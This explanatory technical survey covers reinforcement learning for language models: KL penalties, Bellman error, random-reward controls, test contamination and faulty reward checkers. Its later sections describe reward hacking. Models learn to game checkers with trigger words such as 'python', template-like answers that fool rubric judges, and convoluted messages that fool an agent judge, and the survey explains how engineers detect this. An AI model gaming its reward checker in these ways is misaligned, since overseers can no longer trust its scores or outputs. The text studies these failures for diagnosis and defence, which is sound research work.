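In the two-outcome example, K3++ and K4 each have a value of 0.193 and a slope of 0.222. K5 has a value of 0.223 and a slope of 0.300, the same slope as when K3 is used in the loss. An engineer who uses K5 therefore gets the reversed divergence on purpose, and the logged number matches the penalty that training applies.

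Zhang and Ba also reduce the noise with Top-k KL, which computes the penalty exactly for the k most likely tokens and samples one token to represent the rest. They tested it by training a 3-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search engine, using a moving average of the policy's weights as the reference model. With K3 in the loss, the model averaged 34.8% over seven sets of questions. Top-k KL raised this to 36.4% with the intended divergence and to 42.3% with the reversed one. The intended divergence reached 42.5% only when Zhang and Ba added a term that spreads probability over more tokens. Without that term, the reversed divergence, which GRPO's users had been applying by accident, worked better on this task.

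A correct formula can still fail because of faulty code. The training library verl has an option, "k3+", that combines K3's value with K2's slope. In a code fix, MaxwellJryao (2026) reports that this option had always crashed at the first training step that used it. A known-answer test run on the library itself, not only on paper, would have exposed the crash immediately.

### A low Bellman error with wrong values

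An older method in reinforcement learning passes a small test and then fails on realistic data. DQN learns by reducing the gap between the two sides of the Bellman equation, called the **Bellman error**. The **value error** is the distance between an estimate and the true value, which is the reward the program would go on to collect. If the Bellman error is zero for every situation and action, the value error is zero too. Fujimoto, Meger and colleagues (2022), in *Why Should I Trust You, Bellman?*, showed that a small Bellman error guarantees much less about the value error, so "solving the Bellman equation" can be a misleading description of DQN's goal.

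If γ is 0.99 and every estimate is 100 too high, the left side of the Bellman equation is 100 too high and the right side is 99 too high, so the Bellman error is only 1. Estimates that are randomly 1 too high or 1 too low also have an average Bellman error of about 1, though their errors are 100 times smaller.

Missing data make the problem worse. Suppose no action ever earns a reward, so every true value is 0, and the data contain a single move, from situation A to situation B. If a program assigns A a value of 99 and B a value of 100, the mistake can't be detected from the data, because these values satisfy the equation exactly: 99 = 0 + 0.99 · 100.

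Fujimoto and colleagues looked for these effects in simulated robots, whose true values they could measure by letting the robot run. They compared two ways of estimating the value of a fixed policy. Bellman residual minimisation adjusts both sides of the equation to close the gap. Fitted Q-evaluation holds the right side fixed for a while and moves only the left side towards it, much as DQN does with its target network. For a humanoid robot, the results were as follows, with value error as a fraction of the average true value:

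| Training data | Method | Mean squared Bellman error | Value error |
|---|---|---|---|
| The policy's own moves | Bellman residual minimisation | 1.11 | 0.06 |
| The policy's own moves | Fitted Q-evaluation | 45.58 | 0.02 |
| Very noisy moves | Bellman residual minimisation | 0.07 | 0.63 |
| Very noisy moves | Fitted Q-evaluation | 483.69 | 0.10 |

On the noisy data, fitted Q-evaluation had a Bellman error thousands of times higher than the other method's, but its values were about six times as accurate. It had the lower value error on every noisy dataset for all five robots.

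Describing DQN as a program for solving the Bellman equation therefore needs a qualification. Only the correct values satisfy the equation everywhere, but a program can close the gap between the equation's two sides on the moves it has stored without getting closer to those values. Fujimoto and colleagues argue that fitted Q-evaluation succeeds because it applies the equation repeatedly as an update rule, and that its loss is no better a guide to value error than the Bellman error is. Their experiments evaluate a fixed policy, whereas DQN must also find the best action, so the results are only indirect evidence about DQN.

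### What small tests miss

Bellman residual minimisation would pass a known-answer test on a small table that contained every move, because only the true values bring the error to zero there. The fault appears when moves are missing and a network has to estimate their values by generalising from the moves in the data. Fitted Q-evaluation depends on those estimates too. Fujimoto and colleagues note that it needs the network to generalise well during training as well as afterwards, and that this makes the choice of settings more important. A table with a separate entry for each move does not generalise, so it can't test how either method performs when generalisation is needed.

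Scale can also change the correct gradient, because in an answer with many tokens, each token affects which tokens come later. Suppose the outcome in the two-outcome example is the first token of a two-token answer. The policy's distribution over the second token diverges from the reference model's by 1 after the first outcome and by 0 after the second. Making the first outcome more likely now also raises the expected divergence at the second token, which adds 0.8 · 0.2 · 1 = 0.16 to the slope. The correct total is 0.382, but a penalty computed separately for each token omits the added term and still gives 0.222, an error that a test with one-token answers can't detect.

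Researchers disagree about whether to correct the penalty to include each token's effect on the divergence of later tokens. In Tang and Munos's imitation experiment, including this effect reduced the divergence faster. Zhang and Ba recommend leaving it out when models reason at length, because otherwise each token is penalized for the divergence of all the tokens after it. They cite results on their search task, where WARP, an earlier method that includes the effect, averaged 10.6% and ordinary GRPO averaged 31.2%. WARP differs from GRPO in other ways, so this is weak evidence about the penalty alone.

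Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Future-KL Regularized GRPO*, keep the effect on later tokens but warn that, with GRPO, the penalty should not go in the reward, where Shah and colleagues advise putting it. GRPO would then divide the penalty by the group's standard deviation along with the reward. If all the answers in a group are right, for example, only their penalties differ, and the division scales those differences to a standard deviation of 1, however small β is. Yao and colleagues saw training collapse with this arrangement. They instead add the penalty after GRPO has standardised the rewards, which raised the success rate within 16 tries in their main experiment with a large model. Shah and colleagues' runs avoided the problem because RLOO doesn't divide by the standard deviation. K1 in the reward would have passed a test of the penalty alone for both procedures.

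The small tests also assume that the policy being trained produced the answers. Engineers often generate a large batch of answers and use it for several updates, so the later updates use answers from an older policy. Even for the first update, the software that generates answers and the software that trains the model can assign slightly different probabilities to the same answer, according to Hugging Face's documentation. If the answers in the two-outcome example came from an older policy that gave the first outcome a probability of 0.6, K1 in the reward would give a slope of 0.350 instead of 0.222.

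Weighting each answer by the ratio of its new probability to its old one corrects this bias exactly. But an answer's ratio is the product of its tokens' ratios, so a ratio of 1.01 at each of 1,000 tokens gives the whole answer a ratio of about 21,000. A few answers could then dominate the update, so engineers usually weight each token by its own ratio instead, which brings back some bias.

Shah and colleagues tested all four placements by training on answers from policies several updates old, where none of the four has a correct gradient. The two that had been stable on fresh answers, K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss, were still stable. The other two were unstable, as was training without any penalty. Qwen2.5-7B again scored higher on every test with K1 in the reward than with K3 in the loss.

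## Control experiments that show whether the procedure caused the gain

A comparison of test scores shows which trained model is better, but not why training helped. Suppose a model solves 49% of a set of problems before training with correct rewards and 79% afterwards. The rewards may have taught it to solve more problems, but training also changes the model's style and how well it follows the answer format, and those changes might have raised the score whatever the rewards were.

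To check whether rewarding right answers caused the gain, an engineer can repeat the run with the same starting model, questions, update rule and number of steps, but decide each reward by a coin toss. This run serves the same purpose as a placebo in a medical trial. The tosses don't depend on which answers are right, so any gain in this run must have another cause.

In theory, a random reward should produce no gain. If a coin toss decides the reward in the Canberra model, the average update is 0.5 · (0.2 · 0.8 − 0.8 · 0.2), which is zero. The same holds for a large model, because the slopes of the log-probabilities average to zero over the policy's own answers. Individual updates still move the parameters, but in no consistent direction.

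### Training with random rewards

Shao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Rewards*, ran this control on Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialised in mathematics. They trained it using GRPO for 300 steps, with 16 answers per question and no KL penalty, and changed only the reward between runs. Before training, the model solved 49.4% of MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems.

| Reward | An answer earns 1 if | Gain in points |
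|---|---|---|
| Correct | it matches the answer key | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | it matches the untrained model's most common answer | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | it matches a particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | a coin toss comes up heads | 21.4 |
| Format | it contains a filled-in answer box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced almost three quarters of the gain that correct rewards did. Rewarding 70%, 30% or 0.1% of answers at random also produced gains, though at different speeds. Rewarding no answers produced no gain, because GRPO makes no update when all rewards are equal.

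In other model families, Llama and OLMo, random rewards produced little gain or made the models worse, while correct rewards still improved the OLMo models substantially. The result also depended on the test. On AIME 2024, a competition with 30 questions, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 10.2 points with random rewards and 15.3 with correct ones. On AIME 2025, which is newer than all the models, correct rewards had a clear advantage and the gains from the other rewards largely vanished.

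Shao and colleagues traced part of the gain to the model writing Python code in more of its answers. Before training, 65% of its answers contained code, although it couldn't run the code and had to predict the output itself. It was right in 60.9% of the answers with code and 28.0% of those without. Training with random rewards raised the share with code to as much as 95.6%. If both accuracies had stayed the same, that increase alone would have produced roughly half of the observed gain, raising the overall score to about 59%.

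Directly changing the habit gave results that support this account. When Shao and colleagues made the untrained model begin each answer with "Let's solve this using Python", its score rose by 15 points. The same opening lowered Llama3.1-8B-Instruct's score by 21.6 points. Other habits also helped, however. A format reward stopped working when it excluded answers with code, but the incorrect reward with the same exclusion still worked on MATH-500.

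### Clipping and existing habits

These findings don't explain how rewards assigned by coin toss could strengthen a habit when the average update should be zero. Shao and colleagues suggest that clipping, which the calculation above leaves out, is the cause.

GRPO often makes several updates on one batch of answers. Once a token's probability has risen more than 20% above its value when the batch was sampled, clipping cancels further upward pushes but not downward ones. The reverse applies after a fall of more than 20%. With random rewards, upward and downward pushes balance until clipping removes one kind, and the other then pulls the probability back into the permitted range.

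Clipping leaves common tokens more room to rise in probability. The limit is 1.2 times a token's old probability, so a token at 0.85 would have to reach 1.02 before clipping pulled it down, which is impossible. A token at 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024. Common tokens can therefore rise further than rare ones, which makes the model's most frequent behavior even more frequent.

Random rewards raised both accuracy and the use of code when clipping was on. Turning it off eliminated the average gain over several seeds (a seed fixes the random choices in a run), although some runs still reached high scores. Shao and colleagues adopted clipping as their explanation in a February 2026 revision and added that such gains do not reflect "genuine capability improvements".

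Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, *Exploration vs Exploitation*) repeated the experiment with similar settings and reached the opposite conclusion. Runs often improved without clipping and sometimes declined with it. Clipping was active at most 0.2% of the time. They also calculated that the unclipped part of the training signal is typically at least 17 times as large as the correction from clipping. This ratio is weaker evidence than the runs, because the larger part averages to zero, while a small correction in a constant direction can add up over hundreds of updates.

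Chen and colleagues argue that clipping narrows the range of answers the model gives, which helps only if the favoured answers are right. When they trained the same model on harder questions, its accuracy fluctuated without improving much. The conflicting results on clipping may be due to chance, since Shao and colleagues' unclipped runs varied so much that a different handful of seeds could have given the opposite result.

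### Test questions in the training data

Another explanation is **contamination**, the presence of test questions in the data from which the model first learned. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each problem's text and counted how often they reproduced the rest word for word:

| Test | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 3.8% |
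| AMC | 42.2% | 0% |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 0% |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | 0% |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 version | 0% | 0% |

The Qwen model also answered 53.6% of the truncated MATH-500 problems correctly, compared with 2.4% for Llama. On LiveMathBench, the two models got 2% and 1% right. Random rewards helped on the tests that Qwen could complete from memory but did little on AIME 2025, which it could not complete that way.

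Wu and colleagues then generated arithmetic problems that no model could have seen, such as long expressions with random numbers and operations. Correct rewards steadily improved Qwen2.5-Math-7B on these problems. Random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding only wrong answers quickly made the model worse.

The word-for-word completions are strong evidence that the model had seen MATH-500. The arithmetic experiment is weaker evidence that contamination caused the gains, because its problems were of a different type as well as new to the model. A habit that helps with competition problems may not help with evaluating a long expression.

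### The strength of the starting model

Chen and colleagues argue instead that random rewards help models that are already strong. Suppose n of a group's 16 answers are right. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, correct rewards give those n answers a combined score of n(1 − n/16). Random rewards give them a combined score of zero on average, so that whole amount is lost. The average loss is 4 when 8 answers are right and 1.75 when 14 are, so strong models lose less.

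But the two expressions are equal, so random rewards lose the whole signal on average, however strong the model is. A strong model loses less only because it had less to gain from correct rewards. The calculation may help explain why strong models' scores fluctuate less during training, but not why the scores rise.

The experiments are more persuasive. A Llama model that had learned to reason from a stronger model's answers improved with random rewards, though ordinary Llama models do not. The small Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B did not make similar gains, although it probably had the same exposure to the test. Shao and colleagues did see that model improve, but slowly. The improved Llama model may still be contaminated, because Chen and colleagues report signs of contamination in both its base model and its teacher.

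Part of the gain may also come from understating the untrained model's score. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu reviewed seven popular papers on reinforcement learning, including *Spurious Rewards*, and found that most reported lower scores for the untrained models than official or standardised evaluations did. In quite a few cases, the trained model did worse than a properly measured untrained one. The untrained model's score can depend heavily on the prompt. In Shao and colleagues' own tests, untrained Qwen2.5-Math-7B scored 68.8% on MATH-500 with a paragraph of meaningless Latin placeholder text in the prompt, almost as high as after training with random rewards and the usual prompt. Wu and colleagues similarly found that the model did much better without the chat format than with it, which means that much of its apparent improvement came from adapting to that format.

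### Random rewards as a probe

By late 2026 researchers had begun to use random rewards to measure what a model could already do. In *Probe with Participation Trophies*, Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) prove that if rewards are independent of the answers and nothing else in training depends on the checker, replacing the checker with any other doesn't change the distribution of training runs. The model therefore can't learn from the rewards which answers are right, and any gain must draw on its earlier learning and the prompts.

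They applied the probe to saved versions of OLMo-2-7B, using newly generated arithmetic word problems. Early in the model's first training stage, neither correct nor random rewards helped. At the end of that stage, correct rewards raised accuracy by an average of 79.5 points from 2.5%, while random rewards raised it by only 4.3. Slightly later, after the model had begun training on more selective data, random rewards raised accuracy by 26.8 points from 13.5%.

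The problems were new, so Mao and colleagues' results suggest that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They also challenge Chen and colleagues' account. In another experiment, the last two of these versions learned from the same answers with the same random rewards, 16 times for each of two sets of answers. On one set, the later version gained 4.5 points on average and the earlier one 0.6. On the other, the gains were 13.7 and 2.9. Since both versions learned from the same answers and rewards, the quality of the answers can't explain the difference.

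The prompt can also affect the gain. Mao and colleagues replaced the questions with random tokens but kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem. In one of 32 runs, accuracy on real problems rose from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, it never exceeded 23%. The model can't have learned to solve problems from random tokens, so it may only have become more reliable at producing answers it could already find. Mao and colleagues accept that the mechanism could be this superficial.

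The probe is also noisy. Four of the eight runs behind the 26.8-point average gain ended between 59% and 77.5%, and the others gained far less. Across twelve versions from the later stage, the average effect ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to the 26.8-point gain, and only three versions gained more than 10 points. Mao and colleagues often report the best run, but choosing it by test score reintroduces information about correctness. The average over runs is the measure that fits their proof.

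In their October survey, *Checking the Checkers*, Gupta and Joshi (2026) still treat the cause of the gain from random rewards as an open question. The proposed causes can operate together. A model may already have learned useful methods or memorized answers, and almost any change that makes it use them more often will raise its score. None of the proposed explanations is that random rewards teach the model mathematics.

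### PPO and its code-level details

Controls can also show which part of an update rule caused a gain. In *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) examined why PPO outperformed its predecessor, TRPO (trust region policy optimisation). TRPO limits the KL divergence between successive policies, and PPO replaces that limit with clipping, which GRPO later adopted. Many researchers attributed PPO's higher scores to clipping.

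But PPO's standard code also contained nine details that its paper barely described or left out, such as rescaling the rewards and gradually lowering the learning rate. Engstrom and colleagues tested both algorithms with and without such details on simulated robots, training at least 80 agents for each average reward:

| Robot | TRPO | TRPO with details | PPO without details | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
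| Walker | 2,791 | 3,050 | 2,735 | 3,292 |
| Hopper | 2,043 | 2,466 | 2,142 | 2,513 |
| Humanoid | 586 | 1,030 | 674 | 806 |

The usual comparison is between the first and last columns, where PPO has the details and TRPO doesn't, and PPO leads by 220 to 501 points. When neither algorithm has the details, PPO leads by at most 99 points and loses on the walker. When both have them, TRPO wins on the humanoid, but this comparison slightly favours TRPO because Engstrom and colleagues searched for its best combination of details and gave PPO the standard set.

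They also removed clipping from PPO and searched for the implementation details that worked best without it. This version scored about the same as standard PPO on the humanoid task (831) but well below it on the walker task (2,867). Clipping may therefore help on some tasks, but the original comparison could not have shown how much.

### A protocol for attributing a gain

An engineer who wants to credit a gain to the training procedure can take these steps:

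1. **Measure the starting model fairly.** Try several prompts and answer formats, and include a few worked examples, before any training. The trained model should beat the best of these scores.
2. **Train with an uninformative reward.** Keep everything else the same, including the number of updates. Some of Shao and colleagues' runs without clipping made only an eighth as many updates as the runs they were compared with, which weakens the comparison. A format reward is a useful second control, because it shows how much the model gains just by presenting its answers properly.
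3. **Repeat both runs on a second model family.** The families should have learned from different data, since two Qwen models may share the same habits and the same leaked questions.
4. **Test on problems newer than the model.** Freshly generated problems also work if they resemble the intended task. On an older test, asking the model to complete truncated questions gives a rough check for leaks.
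5. **Use several seeds and report every run.** If half of all random-reward runs take off, as in one of Mao and colleagues' experiments, a single control run will miss the effect half the time. Four runs will all miss it about 6% of the time.
6. **Match the code-level details.** If the claim is that a new update rule beats an old one, both should have the same extras and the same amount of tuning.

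The best estimate of what the reward information contributed is the average gain with correct rewards minus the average gain with random rewards. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500, correct rewards raised the score by an average of 29.1 points, which is 7.7 points more than random rewards did. This difference may understate what the model learned. With correct rewards, the share of answers with code rose and then fell as the model got better at solving problems in ordinary language, so the two kinds of reward reached similar scores in partly different ways.

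A control run takes as much compute as the run it checks, and each of Shao and colleagues' runs took about a day on eight high-end chips. An engineer without enough compute for every control could start with the fair baseline, which needs no training and might remove the apparent gain by itself.

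## When the reward checker errs

Unlike a coin toss, a real checker provides a good deal of information about which answers are right, but it still makes mistakes, and the update rule reinforces whatever the checker accepts. The checker is therefore as much a part of the training procedure as the update rule, and engineers can analyse it in the same way.

Its **false-positive rate** is the share of wrong answers that it accepts. Its **false-negative rate** is the share of right answers that it rejects.

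### Random errors

Suppose the errors are random, meaning that they depend on whether an answer is right and on nothing else about it. Call the false-positive rate a and the false-negative rate b. A right answer then earns 1 − b on average, and a wrong one earns a. If the policy answers correctly with probability t, its average reward is

t · (1 − b) + (1 − t) · a = a + (1 − a − b) · t

The first a is a constant, so the slope of the average reward is the slope of t multiplied by **J** = 1 − a − b. With error rates of 0.1 and 0.3, J is 0.6, so the average REINFORCE update in the Canberra model falls from 0.16 to 0.096 but still points towards the right answer.

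Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, derived what this implies for GRPO. If J is positive, training reaches the same end point as with a perfect checker but takes longer, about twice as long when J is 0.5. If J is zero, as with a coin toss, training has no consistent direction. If J is negative, the checker is more likely to accept a wrong answer than a right one, and training makes the model worse until it is almost never right.

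They tested these predictions by training a 3-billion-parameter model to write Python programs and randomly flipping the verdicts of the unit tests, the small automatic tests that decide whether a program works. Before training, the model solved 12.8% of the validation problems. After two passes through the training data, the results were:

| J | False-positive rate | False-negative rate | Problems solved |
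|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% |
| 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.6% |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.7 | 16.0% |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0 | 14.6% |
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 13.4% |
| −0.1 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.2% |

The direction of change agrees with the theory. The runs were too short to show whether the noisy ones would eventually have caught up.

The two runs with a J of 0.3 differ because GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's rewards. False negatives make rewards rarer, which lowers the standard deviation and enlarges the update. On a question the model gets right 13% of the time, with eight answers per group, the average update is about 25% larger when all the errors are false negatives than when all are false positives.

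A KL penalty changes the prediction for positive J, because a weaker reward signal then leaves the trained model closer to the reference model, however long training lasts. In the Canberra model with β = 0.5, the right answer has a probability of 0.65 at the RLHF optimum if the checker is perfect and 0.45 if J is 0.6.

Some models also tolerate noise much better than others. Gupta and Joshi cite a study that flipped the rewards on a fixed share of questions. With 40% flipped, Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% without noise. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with 30% flipped, even though J was then 0.4, which in theory should only slow learning.

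### Errors that a model can learn to trigger

The calculation assumes that the error rates stay constant while the policy changes. But many checkers make systematic errors that depend on a feature of the answer, such as its format or a particular word. If that feature earns a reward, training can make it more common, which raises the false-positive rate.

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, studied this with sums of decimal numbers, where an exact checker is available. They deliberately added one fault at a time to that checker, trained two models with it and tested them with the exact version:

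| Checker used in training | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No errors | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of wrong answers at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of right answers at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers less than 10% off | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
| Accepts anything containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

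The two trigger words had such different effects because they led to different behaviour. Models trained with the "Certainly" trigger put the word at the start of an otherwise ordinary calculation. Soon almost every answer contained it and earned the reward, so there were almost no differences in reward left to learn from, and progress stopped. Models trained with the "python" trigger wrote a short program, which they could not run, and made up its output. Training rewarded this habit even though it produced wrong answers, and the models lost the ability they had started with.

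Egashira and colleagues explain the outcomes by two quantities. One is how common the triggered behaviour is before training. The other is its **conditional advantage**, which measures how much better or worse than average the answers containing the trigger are, according to the exact checker. They tested the explanation by training a separate model for each of 51 three-word phrases. Four of them show the pattern:

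| Phrase that earns the reward | Share of answers before training | Conditional advantage | Final success |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

A phrase that accompanies right answers spreads with them, and success levels off. A common phrase that accompanies wrong answers causes collapse, while a rare one tends to die out because the model learns to answer correctly without it before it can spread.

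The "python" trigger did much less damage when it was not always rewarded. When it was rewarded 80% of the time, the Qwen model began to collapse but started to recover after about 100 steps. When it was rewarded half the time, neither model exploited it, and training was only slightly slower than with a perfect checker. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) gives a rule that helps explain this. Under GRPO, a pattern is reinforced only while the checker accepts it more often than the average answer to the same question. At the start, the models were right about 20% of the time, so a trigger that worked half the time was rewarded more often than ordinary arithmetic. Once the models were right more than half the time, it was rewarded less often. Ordinary arithmetic can never be rewarded more often than a trigger that always works.

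The checker's overall error rate at the start therefore does not reliably predict the outcome. Egashira and colleagues also tried accepting near misses on only one side of the right answer. This checker initially made fewer errors than the two-sided version but produced worse models, probably because it trained them to consistently overestimate or underestimate. The outcome also depends on the starting model. An instruction-tuned Qwen model never wrote the word "python" during training, so the same fault did not harm it.

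False negatives are usually less dangerous because a model gets more reward by avoiding them. When the checker rejected every answer in English, its false-negative rate began near 1, but the Qwen model learned to answer in Chinese and then improved at arithmetic.

Using the exact checker for some of the training steps also helped. One step in ten was enough to turn most of the plateaus into delays, but preventing the "python" collapse required the exact checker on every second step. In most cases, the trigger remained in the answers. Once every answer contains it, the model learns only from the steps with the exact checker.

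### How often real checkers err

Gupta and Joshi's survey covers 58 studies of checker errors. Programs that compare an answer with a key mostly err by rejecting right answers. For example, a program that compares text may reject "0.5" when the key is "1/2". On mathematics, at least 99% of the answers such programs accept are right, but on average they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers. On general science questions, they accept 35% to 58% of right answers. These rates depend heavily on how engineers set up the programs. Four configurations of widely used mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewritten answers, all mathematically identical to the key.

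Unit tests mostly err by accepting wrong programs, because a few tests can't cover everything a program might do. The original tests for MBPP, a collection of short Python problems, accept 15.3% of a starting model's programs that a much larger set of tests rejects. In a study of larger software repairs, for 28.5% of the tasks sampled, a search for faults found a repair that passed the tests but was known to be wrong. But when language models wrote the tests, 61.9% of the tests rejected the correct repair. Even a proof checker certifies only that a proof establishes the formal statement, which may not express the intended problem.

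Language models used as judges also tend to accept too many wrong answers. On MATH-500, one judge had a false-positive rate of 33.6% and a false-negative rate of 16.2%, for a J of about 0.50. A rule-based checker in the same study accepted no wrong answers and rejected 10.4% of right ones, for a J of about 0.90. Some judges can even accept responses with no content. In one study, such responses raised the average false-positive rate to 80.6% for a judge based on Llama-3-70B and to 6.0% for one based on OpenAI's o1.

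These rates come from fixed sets of answers, and a checker can become less reliable as the answers change. One judge working without an answer key rejected 68% of wrong answers from weak models but only 17% of those from strong ones.

### Which errors will training exploit?

Naturally occurring errors in a reward checker don't always do harm. Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained small coding models on MBPP with either the original tests, about three per problem, or a larger set of about 105. In the main experiment, the original tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points. But the models trained with the larger set scored only 0.20 points higher on new problems, and the share of wrong programs that earned a reward did not grow over 400 steps.

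The wrong programs had little in common. In the largest group that Zhang examined, all 55 were different, so no single habit would have earned rewards across many problems. The untrained models already produced the same kinds of errors. Zhang could also predict where the false positives would occur by running both sets of tests on 16 programs per problem before training. According to Gupta and Joshi, replacing the 18 worst sets of tests would remove about half of the false positives.

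A judge with one general weakness is a greater risk. In one study that Gupta and Joshi cite, 94% of the model's outputs became the same empty phrase.

Lyu and colleagues looked for a way to predict which of the judge's weaknesses a model will exploit first. For each answer pattern known to fool the judge, they multiplied how often the starting model produces it by how often the judge accepts it. Suppose training samples 256 answers per step. If a pattern appears in 0.2% of answers and the judge accepts it 90% of the time, it earns about 0.5 rewards per step. If another appears in 4% of answers and the judge accepts it 60% of the time, it earns about 6, so the model should exploit the second pattern first.

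They tested this with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and seven judges. The model almost never produced any of the 14 patterns by itself, so they first fine-tuned it to produce them more often. In all 12 main runs where the model exploited the judge, it first exploited the pattern with the highest product. The pattern that the judge accepted most often came first in only 6 of them. All 12 runs used hard questions. Other rewards are rare on these questions, so GRPO gives an accepted pattern about 2.6 times as much weight as it does on easy ones.

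Engineers can make the same calculation before training, but only for weaknesses they already know about. *Gaia2* (2026), which presents a set of tests for AI agents, describes a weakness its developers discovered during training. An agent trained with the checker learned to write messages so convoluted that the judge inside the checker wrongly accepted them. Adding a style check stopped this. The developers also tested the checker on reference solutions they had altered in ways known to keep or destroy correctness. This shows, without any training, when the checker rejects correct solutions and when it accepts incorrect ones.

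### Rising reward, falling quality

Engineers can't tell from the training reward that a model is exploiting the checker, because every false positive raises the reward. They need a second measure that training does not use.

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) compared two judges while training a model to answer medical questions. Each question had a rubric, or list of criteria, and the reward depended on which criteria a cheap judge decided the answer met. Every 20 steps, the cheap judge and a stronger one from another company both marked the model's answers to a separate set of questions. Both scores rose at first. The stronger judge's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then fell, while the cheap judge's score kept rising to 72%. The gap between them grew from 29 to 44 points.

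A fixed bias in either judge can't explain why one curve falls while the other rises. A judge that always scores five points too low shifts its whole curve down without changing its shape. But the stronger judge might have become harsher as the model's style changed, so Yang and colleagues also examined the answers. They found increasingly uniform, template-like writing, which supports the explanation that the model was exploiting the weaker judge.

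Their remedy is to leave out a random part of the rubric at each step, so that no criterion counts toward the reward every time. In a similar experiment with science questions, the stronger judge's average score late in training was 57.4% with this remedy and 50.4% without it. The score still fell more than 16 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without the remedy.

A more sensitive measure covers only what the model has just learned. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, used a panel of three strong judges from different companies to mark answers to 300 held-out questions every 25 training steps. They took the criteria that the training judge had begun to credit since the previous check and calculated the share that all three panel judges rejected. On medical questions, this share rose from 39% to 65% with a weak training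 judge but stayed between 15% and 21% with a stronger one. The model trained with the weak judge also declined on HealthBench, a separate medical benchmark, where it peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450.

Even after training with the stronger judge, judges comparing whole answers without the rubric preferred the untrained model's answer on 78.4% of questions, according to Gupta and Joshi. The rubric mostly rewarded completeness, and training had made the answers more complete but less accurate and less concise. An even better judge would not have helped, because the fault was in the goal written into the rubric. Even with a sound goal and a perfect checker, a model can end up with bad habits for other reasons.

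To build such a measure, engineers can set aside a fixed set of questions and have both the training checker and a more reliable one mark the same answers. The second could be an exact program, a larger set of tests, human experts or a panel of stronger models. Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both error rates on the model's own answers at the start and end of training, since a checker's error rates on other models' answers may not apply.

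The cost is manageable because the better judge needs to mark only a sample of answers. Suppose training marks 1,000 answers per step and the better judge costs 20 times as much per answer, as it did for Yang and colleagues. Using it for every answer would multiply the cost of marking by 20, whereas using it on 300 answers every 20 steps would add 30%.

Experiments with artificial faults suggest how often to check for reward hacking. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a testbed that gives judges known biases. Gupta and Joshi report that models began to exploit six of the eight biases after 68 to 478 steps and never exploited the other two. Checking every 20 or 25 steps would allow two or three measurements before the earliest exploitation began.

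A single low score is weak evidence, because with 300 right-or-wrong marks and a success rate near 30%, chance alone typically moves the score by two or three percentage points. Lyu and colleagues counted a pattern as exploited only if it stayed above a threshold for two checks in a row.

The second measure can fail as well. In one study that Gupta and Joshi describe, policies trained with judges that reason before deciding produced answers that also fooled the stronger judge used for evaluation. People should therefore read some of the answers themselves.

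### The goblins in ChatGPT

Readers noticed a checker error in a widely used product, though no evaluation score had fallen and no training metric had jumped. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (April 2026) explains why its models had begun to mention goblins, gremlins and other creatures in their metaphors. After GPT-5.1 launched in November 2025, users complained that the model was too familiar in conversation. OpenAI checked for verbal habits, and a safety researcher who had seen a few goblins asked for them to be included. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and use of "gremlin" by 52%. These increases did not seem alarming at the time.

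The mentions increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI found where they were concentrated. ChatGPT let users choose a personality, and one option, "Nerdy", came with instructions to be playful and enthusiastic about knowledge. Nerdy responses made up 2.5% of the total but contained 66.7% of the mentions of "goblin". On average, a Nerdy response had about 78 times as many mentions as other responses did.

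To find the cause, OpenAI used Codex, its coding agent, to compare answers to the same training task with and without the creature words. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because, in 76.2% of the datasets examined, it gave higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins or gremlins. Comparing answers to the same task was the right test because differences between tasks could otherwise be mistaken for a preference for certain words.

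The reward applied only when the model had the Nerdy instructions, but the habit also appeared without them. OpenAI measured how often the creatures came up during training with and without the instructions, and the two rates rose by nearly the same proportion. OpenAI proposes a feedback loop in which the reward made goblins more common in the model's answers, some of those answers became examples for later supervised training, and those examples strengthened the habit. It found many mentions of goblins and gremlins in the supervised training data for GPT-5.5, along with raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons.

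The evidence that this reward favoured creature words is strong, but it is weaker on how the habit spread, because OpenAI describes no control run that left out only the reward. GPT-5.5 does fit the explanation, since it launched without the Nerdy personality and still mentioned the creatures even more often than GPT-5.4.

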